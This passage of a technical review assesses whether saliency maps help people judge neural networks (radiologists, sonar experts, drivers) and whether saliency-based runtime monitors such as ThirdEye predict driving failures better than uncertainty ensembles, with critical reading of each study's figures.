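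*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes from these experiments that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table supports this for the misclassified photographs, where participants scored 10 points lower with the uninformative map than with no map. The uninformative map made little difference in the other two tasks.

Deciding whether to release a network is harder than predicting its answers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) showed 200 people outputs of a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers told only one of two groups that shortcuts were possible.

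| What participants saw | Sound network, not told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty network by one point to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower it further. Only participants who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the faulty network. Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a feature the user has named, so someone has to think of the feature first.

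Part of the difficulty lies in the maps themselves. Adebayo and colleagues added a small tag to dog photographs and measured how closely SmoothGrad maps resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.76 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that ignored it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound network relied on it. A blurred background was an even harder shortcut to find, because the maps did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew what to look for.

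*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. But an engineer looking at a picture might not notice a difference that appears in the score.

Whether saliency maps help also depends on the kind of fault. Müller describes an experiment in which maps helped people judge a network more realistically when it relied on shortcuts, but not when it had wrongly labelled training data, reset weights or out-of-distribution inputs. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the network by its labels.

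Newer studies have not settled the question. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who already had concept explanations were 75% accurate without saliency maps and 81.7% accurate with them, but the study had too few participants to rule out chance (p = 0.09). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether maps gave enough information and made them trust a classification. High ratings would not show that the students could find a fault. Müller cites several studies in which maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate.

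### Clinicians and sonar experts

A radiologist who uses a classifier supervises it one patient at a time. Suppose the classifier reports a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), but the saliency map highlights only a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) suggests that the radiologist could then confidently reject the prediction.

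Experiments with experts have mostly been disappointing. According to Müller, clinicians usually diagnosed no better with maps than with the same AI support without them. In one study, maps helped physicians diagnose a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. Maps also did not make sonar experts more accurate when they looked for mines. These experts are the closest comparison here to remote operators of a vehicle. In a randomised study, explanations failed to offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, cite this study as a reason for caution.

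Their own study tested a rule that a reader might follow, which is to trust a finding if the map highlights the chest. It had no human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. For each finding, they divided the share of the map's brightness that fell within the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. A value of 1 means that the map was, on average, as bright inside the chest as outside it.

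The table shows the share of false alarms among the findings that the convolutional network reported.

| Findings kept | Training hospital | Vietnamese hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.6% | 56.6% |
| Half with the maps most concentrated on the chest | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Half with the scores furthest above the threshold | – | 42.1% |

Trusting the plausible maps gave slightly worse results at the training hospital. In Vietnam it helped, but less than trusting the higher scores did. A rule that a radiologist learned at one hospital could therefore mislead them at another. The maps also often highlighted the wrong place. On a set of X-rays from the second American hospital, the brightest point lay on the abnormality in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists chose.

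### Drivers and passengers

Drivers have less time than radiologists and need to watch the road. Most displays tested with drivers show something simpler than a saliency map, such as boxes around the objects the car has detected.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays on 48 drivers in a motion simulator. Each driver encountered six failures in which the car missed a hazard and gave no alarm. In one, a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle, much like the pedestrian behind the van. One group saw boxes around detected objects on the windscreen, a second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The only clue that the car had missed a hazard was the lack of a box around it or a planned path that ran straight into it.

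This makes good use of a person, who can see the pedestrian directly and notice that her box is absent. The results differed by measure:

- **Trust** rose by 16 points with the planned path and by 21 with both displays, on a scale where the average was 46. Boxes alone had no significant effect.
- **Awareness of the situation**, which drivers rated themselves, rose by 0.6 points with boxes alone, from an overall average of 5.2. Drivers who saw both displays rated it lower than those who saw only boxes.
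- **Correct intervention** showed no significant direct effect of the display. Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded cases, and darkness and hidden hazards clearly made success less likely.

The gain in trust is worrying because the car failed in all six test situations. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which displays raised awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so success may have raised the ratings. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate direct benefit.

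The simulator counted a takeover as successful once the driver steered or braked firmly enough in time, and then skipped the rest of the event, so it did not test whether the car would have avoided the collision. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, barely more than the 14 metres it needs to stop under firm braking.

Other studies measured fewer of the steps between seeing a display and acting on it. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers onto real roads and compared displays of what the car perceived, what it paid attention to, or both. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) gave each of 340 online participants explanations at one of three levels.

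| Study | Trust | Awareness | Workload | Correct intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Higher with the planned path | Higher with boxes alone | No separate rating | No significant direct effect |
| Kim and colleagues | Higher when passengers saw what the car perceived | Higher with the same display | No increase | Not applicable to passengers |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Highest at the middle level | Not reported | Also higher at the middle level | Not reported |

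None of these studies measured crashes or injuries, so they cannot show that a display makes driving safer. The simulator experiment comes closest.

A display can also show the car's uncertainty. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* reports on 215 people who watched videos in a simulator while the car drove itself. One design showed uncertainty as a bar near the video, another interrupted the video when the car was uncertain, and a third did both. The interruptions made people start to alternate between watching the video and monitoring the car. They had this effect by signalling only that something was uncertain, without showing which pixels had influenced the network.

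Constant explanations can overload drivers, and *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) recommends giving explanations only at moments such as a takeover request or a sensor failure. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, would also take the driver's gaze into account. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant if the driver has already seen her but may be critical if not.

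Both proposals work best when the car has recognised the danger. Kim and colleagues suggest using the calculated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation. If the car has missed a pedestrian, that risk may stay low, and the display would remain off when the driver most needs it.

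## Does monitoring saliency maps at runtime warn of failures?

A monitor can check saliency maps automatically, on the assumption that unusual maps signal unusual conditions. On a clear road, a steering network's map might be bright along both edges of the lane. If snow covers the markings, the bright regions may scatter over trees and sky. To detect the change, the monitor needs only a record of the network's maps from when the car drives well, not a rule for which regions the network should use.

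An unfaithful saliency map, one that misrepresents what the network used, could still warn of failures if it changes in a regular way before they happen. Monitoring the maps is worthwhile if they give a better warning than signals that take less computation.

### Unfamiliar scenes, unfamiliar maps

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, used saliency maps to recognise scenes unlike the training data:

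1. VisualBackProp computes a map of each training image for a steering network.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, learns to reproduce these maps. Each map has 9,600 pixels but the autoencoder's narrowest layer has only 16 units, so it should rebuild only familiar kinds of map well.
3. In operation, the software compares each new map with its reconstruction. A poor match marks the scene as novel.

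The comparison uses structural similarity, which measures how closely small patches match in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. In one example, a noisy copy of a picture and a brightened copy had almost the same average squared pixel error, 91.7 and 90.6, but the structural similarity to the original was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brightened one.

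The system was trained on images from real roads in California and tested on 500 other road images and 500 images from a model car on an indoor track. The average similarity was about 0.7 for the road images and almost 0 for the track images, and the system marked every track image as novel. It separated noisy road images from clean ones less clearly, because some lane markings were still visible in the noisy images' saliency maps.

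A Californian road and an indoor racetrack are easy to tell apart, though. Chen and colleagues show that saliency maps worked better than plain camera images when both were compared using squared error, but they do not report testing camera images with structural similarity. They also state that they do not try to determine whether the steering output is correct, and a network may steer well in a novel scene.

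### Predicting the size of a steering error

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a version of PilotNet on 54,000 camera images and computed its VisualBackProp saliency maps. They then trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from each map and, for comparison, another to predict it from the camera images. The table shows the share of errors above five degrees that each predictor recognised.

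| Steering angle | From saliency maps | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped most on gentle curves and made no difference on the sharpest ones. But these figures measure only recall. Mohseni and colleagues do not report false alarms, and a predictor that flagged a large error in every frame would score 100%. Some of the errors may also have had little to do with perception, because PilotNet received no route information and so could not predict which way the human driver would turn at a junction.

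Saliency maps were attractive at the time because the alternatives seemed too slow. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a version of Monte Carlo dropout for PilotNet that needed 128 passes per frame. VisualBackProp adds less computation than one extra pass. Neither 2019 experiment compared saliency maps with an uncertainty estimate.

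### How ThirdEye turns a map into an alarm

ThirdEye, a 2022 monitor by Stocco and colleagues, needs no examples of failures. It monitors DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network, closely related to PilotNet, that outputs a steering angle between −25 and +25 degrees.

1. For each frame, SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. The software reduces the map to one number, in one of the three ways described below.
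3. It takes the highest number in each one-second window.
4. It raises an alarm if this number exceeds a threshold set on sunny laps, so that about 5% of normal windows exceed it.

One version of step 2 scores each map by its average brightness. Stocco and colleagues expected maps to be dimmer and more scattered during bad driving, which would lower this score. But the alarm sounds when the score is high, so if this version works, it must be for a different reason.

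Another version measures the change between consecutive maps, on the theory that an unsure network shifts its focus often. The published formula averages the differences between the pixels of the two maps:

change = average of [new map − previous map]

Without absolute values, gains and losses cancel. If a four-cell map changes from 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, the bright spot has moved across the image, but the result is 0, whereas absolute values would give 0.4. The paper describes its scores as strictly positive, so the software may well use absolute values.

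The last version uses an autoencoder, as Chen and colleagues did, and takes the reconstruction error as the score.

### The claim of 98%

The tests took place in the Udacity simulator, where DAVE-2 drives laps of a closed track at a constant 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). A failure means the car leaves the road. Stocco and colleagues recorded 349 failures, about a third of them in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The others happened in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2, such as ones trained on data with wrong labels.

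The baseline was SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images and ignores the steering network. The main measure was the F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

It strongly favours recall. A monitor with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 91, while one with 50% recall and 100% precision scores 53.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
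|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average brightness | 55% | 89% | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change over time | 44% | 99% | 85 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 44% | 96% | 85 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 57 |

These are averages over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. The paper's main claim is that ThirdEye predicts up to 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead. This matches the recall of the change-over-time version in the earliest window. Its precision in that window was 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false. With a threshold that 5% of normal one-second windows exceed, ordinary driving would produce about 180 false alarms per hour, or one every 20 seconds.

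ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle is probably smaller than the paper's table shows. For severe weather, the table lists an F3 of 33 for SelfOracle, but the listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 68. With that value, SelfOracle's overall F3 would be about 69, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

### The comparison with dropout and ensembles

Two of ThirdEye's developers later took part in a broader test. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. They used the same simulator and drew on the earlier recordings, which in their count contained 265 failures in three groups:

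- **Severe weather** combined rain, snow, fog or night with strong changes in light.
- **Moderate weather** added rain, snow or fog at ten intensities without changing the light.
- **Faulty models** were the damaged versions of DAVE-2, driving in sunshine.

The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angles. Grewal and colleagues tried dropout rates from 5% to 35% with 2 to 128 passes, and ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. They used the change-over-time version of ThirdEye. The table shows the F3 scores, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, and the overall precision and recall.

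| Method | Severe weather | Moderate weather | Faulty models | Average F3 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 96% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 78% | 94% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 37% | 92% |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 60% | 79% |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | 24% | 88% |

ThirdEye came last overall. It caught 88% of the failures, but about three in four of its alarms were false. Raising the number of dropout passes from 32 to 128 did not help, so the long computation that had made dropout look impractical in 2019 was unnecessary here.

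Every method did worse when it had to warn three seconds ahead instead of one. The average F3 fell from 100 to 84 for 50 networks, from 96 to 80 for five, from 89 to 61 for SelfOracle and from 69 to 62 for ThirdEye. At 48 km/h, the car covers 13 metres in one second and 40 in three. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in this simulator that found three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed.

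ThirdEye did poorly except on the faulty models, where it scored 84 to SelfOracle's 57. SelfOracle examines only the camera image, which looks normal until the car has begun to leave its lane, while ThirdEye's maps come from the damaged network. ThirdEye caught 91% of these failures three seconds ahead, more than any other method in the table, but its precision was only 41%.

But that may not mean the monitor can predict when a failure will happen. The threshold came from laps driven by a healthy network, and a damaged network's maps may look abnormal all the time. Stocco and colleagues themselves suggest that such networks are always rather uncertain. This would explain why ThirdEye's recall hardly depends on the warning time, since a monitor that sounds an alarm throughout the drive will also have sounded one three seconds before any crash.

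ThirdEye was also by far the slowest method. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8, dropout with 32 passes took 13.6, and an ensemble of 50 took 17.7. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble. If that ensemble was the one of five, each map took roughly a quarter of a second, five times the interval between frames at 20 frames a second. All timings were measured on an ordinary processor, and a graphics chip would speed up the gradient calculations.

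The ensemble's low computing overhead depends on DAVE-2 being small. Each copy takes up 4.7 megabytes, and the test machine ran all the copies at the same time. Five copies of a large object detector would compete for the same hardware.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

ThirdEye had a higher F3 than SelfOracle in the 2022 test (85 against 57) but a lower one in the 2024 test (66 against 75), although the recordings overlap. Grewal and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in the windows. The 2022 test treated 15 frames as one second in every recording, but the recordings came from machines with different frame rates, so the 2024 test used each recording's actual rate. SelfOracle also had a stricter threshold in 2024. ThirdEye's threshold still allowed 5% false alarms, so its 19-point drop must have causes other than the threshold, such as the windows or the smaller set of failures.

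The methods also used different thresholds. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold that gave it the best F3 on the test failures. ThirdEye's allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal windows, SelfOracle's and dropout's on 1%, and the ensembles' on 0.1%, which correspond to 180, 36 and 3.6 false alarms an hour. Much of ThirdEye's low precision therefore comes from its threshold. A stricter one would have raised its precision but probably lowered its F3, since the reported threshold was chosen for the best F3.

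The precision figures rest on very little normal driving. According to the description of the method, false alarms were counted on sunny laps with a healthy network, one lap for each group of failures. Both papers also describe precision as measured in abnormal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with this. If the method description is right, the perfect precision of 50 networks in severe weather means they raised no false alarm during a single sunny lap. An alarm that stayed silent on that lap but sounded throughout every rainy lap would also have perfect precision, even if the car left the road only once in the rain.

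Another difference may have favoured the ensembles. ThirdEye and SelfOracle worked with the original DAVE-2 networks, but dropout and ensembles required new ones, and Grewal and colleagues kept only those that drove several sunny laps without a mistake. They appear to have run these healthy networks on images recorded while other networks were steering. If so, on the faulty-model drives the ensemble would have measured the uncertainty of healthy networks, not that of the damaged network. In a real car, all members of the ensemble might share the damage, for instance if it came from wrong labels in their common training data.

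The gap between 90 and 66 is still large, and the ensemble of five beat ThirdEye in all three groups. It is unclear whether the ranking holds beyond one small steering network on a simulated track without traffic. When DAVE-2 makes an error, it outputs a wrong steering angle, on which the members of an ensemble can disagree, but a network that misses a pedestrian may produce no output to compare.

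### Saliency as one signal among several

A saliency map that works poorly as a monitor on its own might still add useful information to a confidence score. In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2023 monitor for traffic-sign recognition by Hacker and colleagues that combines three checks: the network's confidence, its response to small changes in the image, and its saliency maps. Another model learns to predict from all three when an error is likely. The survey reports that tests on public sign datasets and simulated driving scenes confirmed the approach, but it does not report how much of the benefit came from the maps. Of the 16 monitors in the survey's overview table, only this one and a 2022 method for detecting unfamiliar or out-of-place objects use saliency or a related attribution method.

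The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues did measure the value saliency maps add, though for diagnosis rather than driving. They first trained an error detector on how far a finding's score lay from the decision threshold and how well the classifier's outputs agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. Then they added a third signal, how concentrated the saliency map was on the chest. The study covered 303,768 decisions for each of two classifiers. The table shows how this addition changed the area under the ROC curve for detecting false findings.

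| Test site | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, USA | +0.002 | 0.000 |
| Second hospital, USA | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Two hospitals, Vietnam | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The results statistically rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from the saliency map anywhere. In Vietnam, the map made the convolutional network's error detector clearly worse. The detector had learned to treat maps concentrated on the chest as a sign of error. Such maps accompanied slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Vietnam.

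Retraining the combination with labelled X-rays from each hospital still did not help with false findings, but in some cases it helped with missed ones, raising the area by 0.02 to 0.05. A car entering unfamiliar conditions would have no such labels.

For one common type of network, there is a mathematical reason to expect little from a map. If the network averages its last feature maps over all positions and then applies a single linear layer, Grad-CAM is based on a map M whose H × W cells satisfy

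sum of all cells of M = H × W × (z − b)

Here z is the score of the class and b is a constant learned in training. With 10 by 10 cells, z = 3 and b = 1, the cells add up to 200, whatever the image shows. The average brightness of this map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, is therefore z minus b. Only the position of the bright cells can add information to the score, and in the X-ray study it added almost none. The equation does not apply to ThirdEye's SmoothGrad maps.

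### Heatmaps of concepts

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use "heatmap" to mean a grid of concept comparisons, not a map of pixels. The rows and columns are 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "ears" and "metallic". Each of the 324 cells records whether a network's features for an image lie closer to the row's concept than to the column's. For an image of a truck, the features should lie closer to "wheels" than to "ears".

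The comparison relies on CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, which places pictures and words in a common space. A linear formula translates the monitored classifier's features into that space, so the monitor does not have to run CLIP. For each class, the monitor stores one typical heatmap for correct answers and one for errors. It flags a new image if the image's heatmap overlaps more with the typical error heatmap than with the typical correct one.

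Hu and colleagues tested this on photographs in ten classes, using a classifier that got 96.7% of them right. They report a detection accuracy of about 80% in their introduction, but in their overall results the monitor caught only 16% of the misclassified images and passed 95% of the correct ones. The 16% is also inconsistent with their results for individual classes, in which the monitor caught between 50% and 100% of the errors. The test included only about 40 misclassified images, or about four per class, so none of these percentages is reliable.

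If the total is right, the monitor would have caught about 7 errors and raised about 60 false alarms. Running CLIP as a second classifier looks much better on the paper's figures. The classifier got 163 of the full set of 5,000 images wrong. CLIP classified 145 of those correctly, and it was wrong on only about 40 images that the classifier got right. Raising an alarm whenever the two disagreed would therefore have caught at least 89% of the errors, with about 40 false alarms. Hu and colleagues rejected this option because CLIP takes too much computation to run alongside the classifier.

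### No replication beyond the simulator

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat ThirdEye's test on an object detector, in real driving, or on a larger driving network. Saliency methods for detectors do exist, and *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, describes one for detectors that use lidar. The obstacle is that each box needs its own map, and a missed object has no box to start from.

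Recent monitors mostly use signals other than saliency maps. The lidar monitor TRIM, from October 2026, uses statistics of the detector's internal activations. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* attributes unreliable outputs to operating conditions instead of pixels. On recorded real driving, its monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did while still letting the car carry out its task.

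Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used two larger driving networks to test the related assumption that a monitor needs to look inside the network. LaneSegNet maps the lanes from camera images, and VAD plans the car's path. The study compared monitors that read internal features with monitors that use only what is visible from outside the network. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for predicting large errors.

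| Network | Monitor with internal features | Monitor without them |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | 0.780 | 0.825, from its predicted lanes |
| VAD | 0.868 | 0.924, from the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path |

Advani proposes measuring what access to a model's internals adds to a monitor that already has the model's inputs and outputs. Advani did not test saliency maps, but this check would suit them too. In the 2024 comparison, ThirdEye scored below SelfOracle, which uses only the camera image, in both kinds of bad weather.
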